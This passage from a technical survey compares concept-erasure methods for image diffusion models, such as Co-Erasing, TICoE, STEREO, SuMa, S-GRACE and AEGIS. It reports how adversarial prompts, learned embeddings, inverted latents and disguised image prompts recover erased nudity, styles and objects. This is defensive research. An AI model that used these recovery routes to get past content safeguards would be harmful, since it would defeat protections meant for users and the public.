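The reference images come from the original model. For nudity, it generates 200 images from the prompt "a photo of nudity", which takes about three minutes, and a classifier discards the poor ones. Van Gogh's style needs only 50. Real explicit photographs worked less well as references. With them, adversarial prompts succeeded 33.9% of the time instead of 17.0%, and FID was 23.9 instead of 18.8. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences between real photographs and what the model has learned to generate.

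Each update uses one randomly chosen reference image. CLIP's image embedding does not fit directly into the layers that process text, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses image examples only to locate unwanted content. Co-Erasing instead uses pretrained parts from IP-Adapter to convert the embedding into four vectors and feed them in alongside the text.

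A generated photo of a church may also contain trees, and training should not erase those. Co-Erasing therefore filters the image features through the concept's name, in a step called text-guided refinement:

refined features = softmax(Q_r K_rᵀ / √d_r) V_r

Here the queries Q_r come from the image encoder, and the keys K_r and values V_r come from the text encoder's output for the word "church". In the published visualisations, this step picks out the cross and Gothic windows but not the trees.

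In the formula, the values being mixed all come from text, so if the code follows it, the picture affects only the weights of the mixture, and most of the picture's visual detail is lost. Li, Xu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

The training target is the same as ESD's, except that the condition c stands for the text and the refined image features together. The objective has no retention loss and no term for the unconditional prediction ε_u. Training updates the whole U-Net. Afterwards, the image branch is no longer needed, so the finished model has its original architecture and takes only text. The image features can therefore improve erasure for text prompts only through the U-Net's shared weights.

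### Results for Co-Erasing

The table compares Co-Erasing with ESD, the method it builds on, and AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts. The unerased model has an FID of 14.8.

| Erased concept and measure | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, adversarial prompts | 76.1% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Nudity, learned embeddings | 74.6% | 39.4% | 19.3% |
| Nudity, FID | 18.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
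| Van Gogh, adversarial prompts | 32% | 2% | 2% |
| Van Gogh, learned embeddings | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| Van Gogh, FID | 18.7 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Church, adversarial prompts | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Church, learned embeddings | 82% | 36% | 16% |
| Church, FID | 21.0 | 18.1 | 21.2 |
| Garbage truck, adversarial prompts | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| Garbage truck, learned embeddings | 80% | 44% | 14% |
| Garbage truck, FID | 24.8 | 18.9 | 25.0 |

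Co-Erasing's advantage is clearest against learned embeddings, which attackers derive from pictures of the concept. For nudity, it also keeps images closer to their prompts than AdvUnlearn does, with a CLIP score of 30.2 against 27.3, but AdvUnlearn has a clearly better FID for churches and garbage trucks.

Li, Xu and colleagues show example portraits from Co-Erasing alone but give figures only for its combination with MACE. When the combination erased one celebrity, recognition of that person fell from 0.5% with MACE alone to 0%, and recognition of other celebrities fell from 93.6% to 93.0%. When it erased 100 celebrities, recognition of them fell from 4.5% to 3.1%, and recognition of others fell from 85.1% to 83.9%. Image features added little here because MACE had already removed most of the faces.

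Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes to erasing nudity:

| Condition during training | Unmodified prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Text and image | 4.3% | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| Refined image | 4.2% | 27.1% | 24.6 |
| Text and refined image | 0.85% | 17.0% | 18.8 |

Image features account for most of the improvement in erasure, but without refinement they do considerable damage. The ten-word list did slightly better than text with unrefined images against adversarial prompts (29.7%), and its FID was five points lower. The full method beats the list only because of refinement. Small differences in FID mean little here, since ESD scores 17.3 in this comparison and 18.2 in the main one, even though its erasure results are the same in both.

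Other groups have found much weaker erasure. Li, Xiong and colleagues report that 18% of unmodified prompts and 56% of adversarial prompts still produced nudity after Co-Erasing. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) reports 17.5% and 70.7%. Different settings for the nudity detector may explain part of the gap. Li, Xu and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75, while the other groups used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5. Li, Xiong and colleagues also counted bare feet and bellies. Even so, Co-Erasing's lead over ESD shrinks to 15 percentage points in one study and about five in the other.

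Bi-Erasing extends Co-Erasing with a second image condition that shows a safe alternative. Training weakens the response to the unwanted image and strengthens the response to the safe one, while masks hide irrelevant background. Adversarial prompts still succeeded in 62.7% of cases.

In one Bi-Erasing ablation, what the model learned from image features did not carry over to text prompts. When Chen and colleagues trained with the two image conditions but no text, plain prompts such as "naked woman" still produced nudity 90% of the time, about the same as before erasure. The rate was 48% with text alone and 32% with both, and adding masks lowered it to 18%. But in the Co-Erasing experiments, training on unrefined image features alone reduced nudity to 5.1%. The test prompts may explain the difference, because those used for Co-Erasing seldom name nudity directly.

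### How TICoE combines phrases and pictures

TICoE covers more wording by mixing phrases. A language model expands "church" into descriptions such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and the text encoder turns each one into an embedding e_i. Every update draws new random weights and uses the mixture

e_c = Σ w_i e_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

This is a convex combination, so it always lies between the original embeddings. Li, Xiong and colleagues call the set of all such mixtures a continuous convex concept manifold. They reason that mixtures stay meaningful, whereas unrestricted sums could produce embeddings that represent nothing.

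The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, with every parameter set to 1/τ. A higher τ makes the weights less even. (The formula and the appendix both show this, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.) At the default τ of 0.7, a bank of 30 phrases gives each phrase an average weight of 0.033 with a standard deviation of 0.027. Most draws therefore blend many phrases and aren't close to any one of them.

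The manifold is also small compared with the space around it. A text condition in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 entries, while mixtures of 30 phrases vary in at most 29 dimensions. TICoE can add a little random noise to each mixture, but a learned embedding could easily lie well outside the region the noisy mixtures cover. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested only text prompts.

On the image side, TICoE does not use an image encoder's features as a condition. It takes one of 200 images generated by the original model, encodes it as a latent and adds noise, much as VisualErase does with its source pictures. It then makes copies of the noisy latent at full, three-quarter and half size. For a 64 × 64 latent, this gives 4,096 + 2,304 + 1,024 = 7,424 positions. A small transformer relates all these positions to one another, and its output h for the full-size copy goes back into the latent:

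z_fused = z_t + λh

with λ = 0.5. The aim of this hierarchical visual representation is to capture both overall shape and local detail, so that training can separate a gun from a camera of similar shape.

The loss uses both the text mixture and the fused latent, and again applies negative guidance, with a strength of 1. The frozen model receives the same mixture and latent to compute the target. Training updates the U-Net and the transformer together.

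Like ESD's, this design's correction may be weak when a latent plainly shows the concept, as the reference pictures do at low noise. The transformer could also lower the loss by changing the latent until the frozen model predicts the same noise with and without the concept, which would leave the U-Net nothing to learn from that example. Li, Xiong and colleagues do not test for either problem.

### Precision on related concepts

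TICoE's strongest results concern objects that resemble the erased one or appear in similar settings. The table shows how often they remained recognisable.

| Erased concept, related object | Unerased | ESD | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, phone | 98.0% | 79.6% | 53.1% | 95.9% |
| Gun, camera | 92.5% | 68.3% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| Gun, umbrella | 96.3% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 96.3% |
| Tench, dolphin | 100% | 94.5% | 87.3% | 98.2% |
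| Tench, whale | 97.8% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 95.5% |
| Tench, goldfish | 98.1% | 75.9% | 48.1% | 96.3% |

Judging from the percentages, each object had only about 45 to 65 test images, but Co-Erasing's losses are too large to be chance. Its developers had reported that the erased model still drew 99% of CIFAR-10 classes and 93% of CIFAR-100 classes recognisably. Most of those classes have little in common with the erased concept, so that test could not reveal this kind of damage.

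TICoE also erased more reliably than Co-Erasing in the same study. Adversarial prompts recovered guns in 2% of cases with TICoE and 10% with Co-Erasing, and Van Gogh's style in 2% and 20%. Both methods were weaker on nudity, which the prompts recovered in 42% of cases with TICoE and 56% with Co-Erasing. Training took 52 minutes for TICoE and 121 for Co-Erasing.

The ablation for guns suggests that the phrases matter more than the pictures. Removing the phrase mixtures raised the success rate of adversarial prompts from 2% to 38%, while removing the hierarchical representation raised it to 16%. Using only the two larger scales gave 26%, worse than using none, and adding a fourth scale gave 10%.

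The other settings also vary unevenly. Banks of 10, 20, 40 and 50 phrases gave 26%, 12%, 20% and 22%, all far above the default version's 2%. Such erratic results suggest that chance, or tuning on the test prompts, contributed to the headline figure.

The ablation does not report how often cameras remained recognisable when either part was missing, although protecting such objects was the main reason for the visual part. The nearest evidence comes from varying λ. Related objects were recognisable 71.4% of the time at λ = 0.25, 92.1% at 0.5 and 79.4% at 1.0. The visual part clearly affects precision, but without a result for λ = 0, it is unclear whether the effect is an improvement.

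### Other encoders, inpainting and inverted latents

Co-Erasing trains the model to respond differently to CLIP features of the concept when they are supplied with its name. TICoE trains the model to denoise pictures of the concept differently when the text describes what they show. The two kinds of training are relevant to different recovery routes, but none of the papers on Co-Erasing, Bi-Erasing and TICoE tests an image prompt, inpainting or an inverted latent. The benchmark from Weng and colleagues and the VisualErase comparisons from Xiang and colleagues do not include the three erasure methods either.

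Co-Erasing is most likely to resist an image prompt when the user attaches the same version of IP-Adapter that supplied its training features. Even then, the user's features would not have passed through the refinement step, and the user might supply them without the concept's name. An adapter built on a different encoder would supply vectors that Co-Erasing did not train on, through different key and value matrices. Bi-Erasing's failure with plain prompts suggests that erasure learned from one kind of condition may not carry over to another. Users may also supply real photographs, while Co-Erasing and TICoE train on generated images.

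Inpainting places part of the concept in the latent. TICoE trains on latents that show the concept, which should help, but it always pairs them with text describing the concept, whereas an inpainting prompt can be neutral or empty. There is even less reason to expect Co-Erasing to resist inpainting, because it extends the objective of ESD, which did little to prevent recovery by inpainting in tests by Lu and colleagues.

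Recovering a concept from an inverted latent with an empty prompt relies on the unconditional prediction ε_u, which neither the Co-Erasing loss nor the TICoE loss constrains. In the VisualErase ablation, training only the conditional prediction did not prevent most text-free recovery. That version trained only the attention layers, while Co-Erasing and TICoE update the whole U-Net, so they may disturb ε_u more.

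Co-Erasing performs well against learned embeddings, but the text-free probe might still recover the concepts it erases. Xiang and colleagues recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in only 8% of attempts with learned embeddings but in 60% with that probe.

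## Adversarial training against embeddings, latents and image prompts

Co-Erasing picks its reference images at random, and TICoE trains on random mixtures of phrases. Neither method checks which inputs still bring the concept back. Adversarial training searches for the input that best restores the concept, trains the model to resist it, and usually repeats the search on the updated model.

### The objective

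In general form, adversarial training solves

min over θ of [ max over a in A of R(θ, a) + λ × retention loss ]

Here a is an input to the model, A is the set of inputs the search may use, and R(θ, a) measures how reliably a makes a model with weights θ produce the concept. The inner search finds the most effective a. The outer update changes θ so that this input no longer produces the concept, and the retention loss preserves the model's other behavior.

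Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, define R as the probability that the output shows the concept, averaged over random starting noise. That is hard to optimise directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes recovery as minimising the distance between the erased model's output and a picture of the concept, but each evaluation then needs a full run of the sampler. Most training methods use a cheaper substitute, the denoising error on noisy pictures of the concept:

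a* = the a that minimises ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, a, t)‖²

In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive this by treating a diffusion model as a classifier. If all descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a description fits a picture is proportional to exp(−average denoising error). An input that helps the model denoise pictures of churches therefore functions as a description of a church for that model. Textual inversion searches for such an input by minimising the same error.

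### Early searches over prompts

Receler (Huang and colleagues, 2023) alternates between searching for a prompt that recovers the erased concept and training the model to resist it. The search appends a few vectors to the concept's name and adjusts them until the erased model's prediction matches the original model's prediction for the name alone. The training step fits small modules, placed after each cross-attention layer and with 0.37% as many weights as the U-Net, to ESD's negative-guidance target. To protect other content, the training also uses attention maps to locate the concept in the image and penalises any output from the modules elsewhere.

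AdvUnlearn keeps ESD's target but replaces the concept's name with an adversarial prompt optimised anew at each update. Its retention loss keeps predictions for a separate set of ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The search slows training. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 31.2 hours for 1,000 updates with 30 search steps each, compared with 5.4 hours with one search step each and 1.0 hour for ESD. *R.A.C.E* (2024) also identifies the computation required by existing attacks as an obstacle to adversarial training, and its own search uses a single noise sample.

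AdvUnlearn can train either the text encoder or the U-Net, and this choice may matter more than the adversarial search. In tests by Srivatsan and colleagues, adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 3.4% of attempts. The rate was 64.8% in tests by Li and colleagues, who applied every method to the U-Net.

### How STEREO separates the search from the erasure

Repeated rounds of erasure damage a model, so STEREO uses the repeatedly erased model only to find adversarial embeddings, then returns to the original model and erases the concept once.

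The first stage starts by erasing the concept's name with an ESD-style method. Textual inversion then uses images generated earlier by the original model to learn an embedding that restores the concept in the erased model. The next erasure includes this embedding, and textual inversion searches for another that still restores the concept. By default, the first stage learns two embeddings, with 3,000 optimisation steps for each.

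The second stage trains the original model on the concept's name and the learned embeddings, choosing one at random for each update. Leaving out a rescaling step, the target at the default strength is

target = ε*_u + (ε*_anchor − ε*_u) − average of (ε*_i − ε*_u)

where ε*_i is the original model's prediction for learned embedding i. The anchor is a prompt that contains the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Its direction combines "parachute" and "sky", and subtracting the average parachute direction leaves roughly "sky". Training uses 200 such prompts, written by GPT-4. The average keeps the negative directions from overpowering the anchor as the number of embeddings grows.

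Srivatsan and colleagues compared the stages on nudity:

| Model | Success of learned embeddings | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 94.7% | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| After the first erasure | 89.5% | 13.4 | 31.0 |
| After all rounds of the first stage | 54.7% | 50.3 | 22.8 |
| Single erasure with ESD's target | 35.8% | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| Single erasure that maps each embedding to a fixed replacement | 86.3% | 19.9 | 29.9 |
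| Single erasure with the anchor target | 4.2% | 15.7 | 30.2 |

Alternating search and erasure therefore ruined the model without making it robust. The embeddings it produced helped only with a better target. The anchor target alone cut the attack success rate to 46.3%. Adding one learned embedding lowered it to 8.4%, and adding a second lowered it to 4.2%.

The same attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 17.0% of attempts after STEREO and 51.8% after AdvUnlearn, compared with 68.0% on the unerased model. For tench, the rates were 9.8%, 91.0% and 97.2%. The test used the same kind of attack as training, though with different pictures, so STEREO should do best under these conditions.

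### Mapping a subspace to a nearby concept

In SuMa, Nguyen and colleagues first asked how many embeddings an erasure has to cover. When they erased one learned embedding, others with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more to it also stopped working. But a new embedding learned on the erased model had a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones. They concluded that a concept occupies a subspace of the embedding space, and that it takes several vectors to span it.

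In their experiments, erasing three embeddings at once with STEREO's second stage was enough to reduce the success rate of new learned embeddings to 3.2%. With two, the rate was 85.3%. Srivatsan and colleagues saw no such sharp drop for nudity, so the number needed probably depends on the concept and on how the search found the embeddings.

SuMa also changes the target. Each search saves two embeddings, one from the end of textual inversion and one from step 50 of 500. For Grumpy Cat, the late embedding shows that particular cat and the early one shows something more like an ordinary cat. If the columns of V are the key or value vectors that a cross-attention layer computes for the early embeddings, the matrix

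P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects any vector onto the subspace they span. Training moves the outputs for the late embeddings onto this subspace and keeps the outputs for the early ones where they were. A further loss maps the concept's name to a general term such as "cat". That loss is essential for some concepts: without it, learned embeddings recovered Elon Musk in 73% of attempts instead of 9%.

The table gives averages for four kinds of concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unerased model has an FID of 17.0.

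| Erased concepts | Learned embeddings, AdvUnlearn | Learned embeddings, STEREO | Learned embeddings, SuMa | FID, STEREO | FID, SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer, garbage truck, golf ball | 76% | 5% | 12% | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| Three celebrities | 77% | 2% | 9% | 26.3 | 17.9 |
| Van Gogh's style | 83% | 0% | 5% | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 | 95% | 3% | 17% | 27.0 | 22.3 |

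In this comparison, SuMa is slightly less robust than STEREO but produces much better images. However, Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented STEREO, and its FID for Van Gogh rose by 11 points in their tests, compared with two in the original tests. Part of SuMa's advantage in image quality may therefore come from the reimplementation.

The choice of step 50 matters because embeddings from step 70 put the reference so close to the concept that the attack succeeds in 37% to 83% of attempts. SuMa also does not suit nudity. Nguyen and colleagues found that even the early embeddings show it, which leaves no nearby safe concept to map to. They suggest combining SuMa with DUO, which handles nudity well but let learned embeddings recover the three characters in 92% of attempts.

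### A cheaper search in the text encoder

S-GRACE, the method from Yin and colleagues, reduces the cost of the search. An accurate estimate of the denoising error averages over many noise samples. On three partly erased models, a search with 100 samples produced embeddings whose images had an average CLIP score of 26.2 with the concept's description. A search with one sample scored 23.8. S-GRACE keeps the single sample but adds a penalty that holds the embedding close to the concept's name in meaning:

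λ[1 − sim(E*(c), E*(a))]

E* is the original text encoder, and sim is cosine similarity. This raised the score to 24.7.

The outer update trains only the text encoder, E. For each adversarial embedding a, the loss is

[1 + sim(E*(c), E(a))] + α[1 − sim(E*(a), E(a))]

The first term pushes the new encoding of a away from the concept, and the second keeps it near its own old encoding. Because a was chosen to mean the concept, these two terms conflict, and a ends up encoding something related to the concept. A third term holds fixed the encodings of 16 anchor words that often appear with the concept.

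Removing the penalty from the search raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate at recovering nudity from 12.7% to 73.9%. Removing either the second part of the loss or the anchors lowered the rate to zero, but only because it ruined the model's image quality (FID of about 90).

After S-GRACE erased Van Gogh's style, none of the three prompt attacks succeeded, and the FID was 13.9. It did much worse on violence and illegal activity, where the tested prompts, unmodified and adversarial combined, succeeded in 22.5% and 50.7% of attempts respectively. The search never found embeddings that captured these concepts well, which limited what the outer update could erase.

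### A learned target in AEGIS

AEGIS searches for an adversarial prompt and, separately, for a better target. ESD's target pushes away from the original model's prediction for one word, such as "nudity". Li and colleagues found that this barely affected predictions for "sexual" and "erotic". They replace the word in the target with a learned embedding c′, chosen to minimise

‖ε*(z_t, c′) − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖² + ‖ε*(z_t, c′) − ε*(z_t, c)‖²

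They interpret c′ as the centre of the family of related words, but the formula does not guarantee this. Its ideal solution is halfway between the original and edited models' predictions for the single word c, and the formula does not include the related words. Using the learned target still reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 52.1% to 8.5%.

The retention loss is ½‖θ − θ_0‖², half the squared distance from the original weights θ_0, so it needs no retention data. Its gradient is g_r = θ − θ_0. When the erasure gradient g_e would carry the weights further away, AEGIS uses

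g = g_e − ω (g_e · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

With ω = 1, this removes the part of the step that increases the distance. Suppose one weight has risen by 1, another has not moved, and the next step would raise the first and lower the second. The corrected step only lowers the second. The factor ω starts at 0 so that early training can concentrate on erasure.

AEGIS takes 2.0 hours, twice as long as ESD. The model's FID was 17.4 after AEGIS erased nudity, compared with 16.7 before. AEGIS was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 26.8% of attempts and Van Gogh's style in 28%. All three attacks in the study use text prompts, so its resistance to learned embeddings is unknown.

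### Comparing the results

These methods share few tests, and their rankings change from study to study. The figures here are for nudity.

| Study | Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embeddings | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivatsan and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 3.4% | 66.3% | 15.8 |
| Srivatsan and colleagues | STEREO | 4.2% | 4.2% | 15.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 57.8% | 15.0 |
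| Yin and colleagues | STEREO | 31.0% | 5.6% | 15.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | S-GRACE | 12.7% | 59.9% | 15.0 |
| Li and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 64.8% | – | 19.3 |
| Li and colleagues | STEREO | 14.1% | – | 18.3 |
| Li and colleagues | AEGIS | 8.5% | – | 17.4 |

In each study, the new method ranks first or nearly first against the attacks it was built to resist. The studies agree well only on learned embeddings, which STEREO resists but AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do not.

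Training times agree even less. Yin and colleagues report 4 minutes for S-GRACE, 40 for STEREO, 90 for Receler and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn. Nguyen and colleagues report 23 minutes for both SuMa and STEREO, but only 15 for AdvUnlearn. Hardware alone can hardly explain the gap for AdvUnlearn, so the settings must have differed too.

### Extending the search to latents and image prompts

Receler, AdvUnlearn, STEREO, SuMa, S-GRACE and AEGIS all search over text inputs. The objective allows any input, so a search over images and latents can also be defined.

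For a **noised concept image**, the search would look for the picture and noise from which the model best restores the concept. At a fixed noise level t, it would minimise

‖z_0 − estimate of z_0‖²

over latents z_0 of concept pictures, perhaps with small changes, and over typical Gaussian noise. The search must not choose t freely, because near t = 0 any working denoiser returns the picture it receives. VisualErase already trains on inputs of this kind, but draws them at random. A search would concentrate its training on the pictures that it redirects least well.

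For an **inverted latent**, the search would minimise

‖G_θ(z_T, ∅) − x‖²

where x is a concept picture, ∅ is the empty prompt and G_θ is the whole sampling process. The starting latent should also look like a random draw. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping ‖z_T‖² within three standard deviations of its average would allow a deviation of only 3.3%, though this would not constrain the latent's direction. The energy check from *TINA+* could add a similar limit at each intermediate step.

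For an **image prompt**, the search would minimise the usual denoising error over an image embedding e, which reaches the denoiser through an adapter. If users can supply only pictures, e should be the encoding of a picture close to a real one. Without this limit, the search could find vectors that no picture produces, and removing them could damage the model without blocking any attack those users could make. If an attacker has the weights and can insert any vector, the search should drop this limit. A related approach adversarially tunes the image encoder instead of the denoiser, and belongs with the adapter defences in the next section.

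### Obstacles to training on latents

A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries per word, far too few to store a latent with 16,384. If a learned embedding brings back a church, the model must have supplied most of the picture. A starting latent can store the whole picture, as the tests on a randomly initialised U-Net showed. Adversarial training would treat a picture recovered this way as knowledge to remove. The simplest way to lower the loss might be to stop reconstructing pictures accurately, an ability photo editors depend on. The retention loss would therefore have to include inverted latents of unrelated photographs, preferably close neighbours of the concept.

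Searching over latents also takes much more computation than searching over text. A text search can evaluate the denoising error at one noise level, with one pass through the denoiser. A search through a 50-step sampler needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes for each adjustment of the latent. With 30 adjustments per weight update, as in the slower version of AdvUnlearn, that makes 1,500 passes in each direction. Ordinary inversion takes less computation because it needs no gradients, but it does not look for the worst case. S-GRACE's ablation shows the danger of cutting the search's computation too far.

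Inverted latents are also specific to the network they were computed on. After an update, a latent may no longer produce the picture, even though a new inversion would. In tests by Weng and colleagues, latents computed on the original model recovered concepts from ESD much less often than latents computed on the erased model. Training on a fixed set of latents could therefore appear to succeed while new inversions could still recover the concept. STEREO can reuse embeddings from earlier rounds because together they cover much of the concept's subspace. Nobody has shown that a few latents cover a concept in the same way, and Rusanovsky and colleagues found ten or more distinct latents for single images, which suggests that they would not.

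### Why robustness carries over only in part

An outer update changes the model's predictions for the inputs the search found. It helps with other inputs only if they lead to similar internal states or depend on the same weights in a similar way.

Resistance to learned embeddings often extends to adversarial prompts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space for embeddings, since a learned embedding can be any vector while UnlearnDiffAtk must combine existing words. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 1.5% of attempts against a model trained on three learned embeddings. Resistance to adversarial prompts does not carry over to learned embeddings, as the results for AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE show. However, the embedding space does not strictly contain the prompt space, because UnlearnDiffAtk optimises several words at once and the embedding attack optimises one vector. This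 may be why Yin and colleagues found that attacks on STEREO succeeded much more often with prompts (31.0%) than with learned embeddings (5.6%).

Transfer from text to latents is weaker still. S-GRACE doesn't change the denoiser, and neither does AdvUnlearn when it trains the text encoder. With an empty prompt, these methods can change only the encoding of the empty text, and features from an image-prompt adapter bypass the text encoder. This would explain why text-free recovery after AdvUnlearn stayed close to the unerased model's level. An advantage of training the encoder is that it can be transferred, and S-GRACE's encoder also reduced nudity when Yin and colleagues moved it to three other models. But anyone with the weights can just as easily put the original encoder back.

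Training the denoiser doesn't reliably prevent text-free recovery either. For nudity and objects, STEREO trains the layers outside cross-attention, which process the image directly, but text-free recovery of both remained high. Its second stage conditions only on text that stands for the concept, so the model is never trained to change its prediction when the text is empty. STEREO did reduce text-free recovery of Van Gogh's style, probably because predictions with and without text share weights.

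Transfer in the other direction looks more promising. VisualErase trains on noisy concept pictures without any adversarial search, yet it withstood nearly all the text attacks in its tests. A plausible reason is that, whatever the prompt or embedding, the concept has to appear in a half-finished latent before it can appear in the final picture, and a denoiser that redirects such latents can still intervene. However, an unfamiliar embedding could override the redirection.

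## Erasure in image-prompt adapters and image encoders

The adversarial methods described so far search over text. If a service later adds image prompts, the images reach the denoiser through a module that was not part of the erasure. This module is usually IP-Adapter, and its design largely determines which erasures can still work.

### How IP-Adapter passes a picture to the denoiser

In the standard version by Ye and colleagues, a projection, made up of a linear layer and a normalisation step, turns CLIP's summary of the picture into four vectors of the same length as the text vectors. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 then adds a second attention term to the text term:

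output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V + λ softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V′

K and V still come from the text, while K′ and V′ come from the four image vectors through new matrices W′_k and W′_v. Training uses about 10 million captioned pictures and adjusts only these matrices and the projection, about 22 million weights in total. The user sets the image term's weight λ when generating, and λ = 0 removes the term. When the picture is the only input, Ye and colleagues use λ = 1 with an empty prompt.

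Closed-form methods such as UCE replace the matrices that produce K and V. The image term contains neither K nor V, so the edit doesn't change it for given queries Q. Suppose one entry of the output measures how strongly a concept is present. Before erasure, the concept's name contributes 0.8 and a picture of it contributes 0.9 before scaling by λ. After erasure, the name contributes −0.3, but the picture's contribution is still 0.9. With both inputs, the total is about −0.08 at λ = 0.25 and 0.6 at λ = 1.

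The edit can affect the image term indirectly, because later layers compute Q from features that the text terms in earlier layers helped shape. With an empty prompt this effect should be small, since UCE is designed to preserve the response to unrelated text. ESD-x also trains the matrix that computes Q, which both terms share. But new queries only change the proportions in which a layer mixes the four rows of V′, so if all four rows carry the concept, every mixture will carry it. ESD-x can change the image term more through the output matrix, which in the usual implementation acts on the sum of both terms.

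Guidance amplifies an image prompt as it does a text prompt, because the unconditional prediction ε_u is computed without either. When an inverted latent is used with an empty prompt, guidance has nothing to amplify. A defence that resists inverted latents by repairing ε_u could therefore still fail against an image prompt.

### Where a defence can act

| Place | What the defence does | Main limit | If the user attaches an unmodified adapter |
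|---|---|---|---|
| Base denoiser | Changes the layers that process the features after the adapter has added its term | A strong image term can override a change that training tied to text | The defence stays in place |
| Adapter | Retrains the projection, W′_k or W′_v so that pictures of the concept yield harmless vectors | It covers only that adapter | The defence is gone |
| Image encoder | Changes the embeddings that pictures receive | Other pictures may lose detail, because the adapter learned to read the original embeddings | The defence survives only if the new adapter uses the edited encoder |
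| Filter on the embedding | Rejects pictures whose embedding is close to the concept | It refuses some harmless pictures and leaves the generator unchanged | The defence survives only if the service still runs the filter |

If a user has downloaded the weights, only changes to the denoiser remain as a defense, and the user can undo those by swapping in the original denoiser if it is public.

### Erased denoisers under image prompts

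Chen, Dong and Xie (*Mind the Trojan Horse*, 2025) tested several defences with disguised pictures, which look harmless but which the encoder represents much like explicit ones. They were concerned that ordinary users might download such a picture and receive explicit images without asking for them. Disguised pictures are a slightly easier test of concept erasure than openly explicit ones. At λ = 1, NudeNet found nudity in 81.4% of the images the undefended model generated from disguised pictures and in 99.2% of those it generated from explicit ones.

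ESD-u should have an advantage here because it edits the layers outside cross-attention, and the adapter doesn't change those layers. When Chen and colleagues attacked it with adversarial text from Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet found nudity in 35.4% of images. With disguised image prompts, the rate was close to 80%, only slightly lower than for the undefended model. Protection weakened as λ rose, so they concluded that ESD-u had not removed the concept of nudity as a whole. This is consistent with ESD-u's loss, which changes the model's response to the concept's name and never includes image features as input.

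They also tested two defences that act during sampling, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Both rely on a text description of nudity, and a larger λ reduces the influence of text relative to the image prompt. Their protection also declined as λ rose, except at SLD's strongest setting. The stronger SLD settings made the output resemble harmless image prompts less, so part of their protection came from reducing the image prompt's influence. ESD-u and the negative prompt preserved this resemblance better but blocked less nudity.

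SafeGen is a particularly useful case because it alters self-attention without using a prompt, and image features pass through self-attention after the adapter adds them. Chen and colleagues tested SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SAFREE, which moves prompt embeddings away from unsafe text, on the larger SDXL. Each cell below gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged, then the share that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged.

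| λ | No defence, SD 1.5 | SafeGen, SD 1.4 | No defence, SDXL | SAFREE, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.5% / 21.7% | 17.7% / 47.3% | 3.3% / 1.6% | 1.3% / 0% |
| 0.50 | 76.0% / 86.5% | 18.2% / 83.4% | 29.8% / 41.8% | 2.6% / 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 83.1% / 94.8% | 17.2% / 95.9% | 57.3% / 79.9% | 13.1% / 34.9% |
| 1.00 | 81.4% / 95.3% | 16.6% / 95.7% | 54.1% / 85.1% | 22.5% / 63.8% |

The two detectors give very different results for SafeGen. NudeNet detects individual body parts and often misses them in poor images, while the safety checker classifies the whole picture. Chen and colleagues found that SafeGen blurred exposed parts in some images, but that the body's shape could remain recognisable and that blurring worked poorly on small and medium-sized figures. The checker may overstate the failure, since at λ = 0.25 it flagged more than twice as many images with SafeGen as without any defence,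 although the base models differed slightly. The true rate probably lies between the two figures. SafeGen seems to hide detail that an image prompt brings in, but does not reliably replace the nude figure with something else.

Chen and colleagues did not test ESD-x, UCE or MACE. They considered such a test inappropriate because adding the adapter effectively modifies the layers these methods depend on. But a service that adds image prompts to a model erased with one of these methods would create the same combination, and the attention formula suggests that UCE in particular would offer little protection.

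### Filtering or hardening the image embedding

The simplest filter compares the picture's embedding with CLIP's embedding of the word "Nudity". For the encoder used with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.169 for harmless pictures and 0.296 for disguised ones, with standard deviations of 0.028 and 0.011. A threshold between those averages would separate the two groups well. The gap was narrower for other generators. For Kolors, harmless pictures averaged 0.145 and one kind of disguised picture averaged 0.191, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.027. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about one picture in six.

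These figures also come from pictures that nobody designed to pass the filter. A user who unknowingly uploads a disguised painting gets a refusal, even though the request was harmless.

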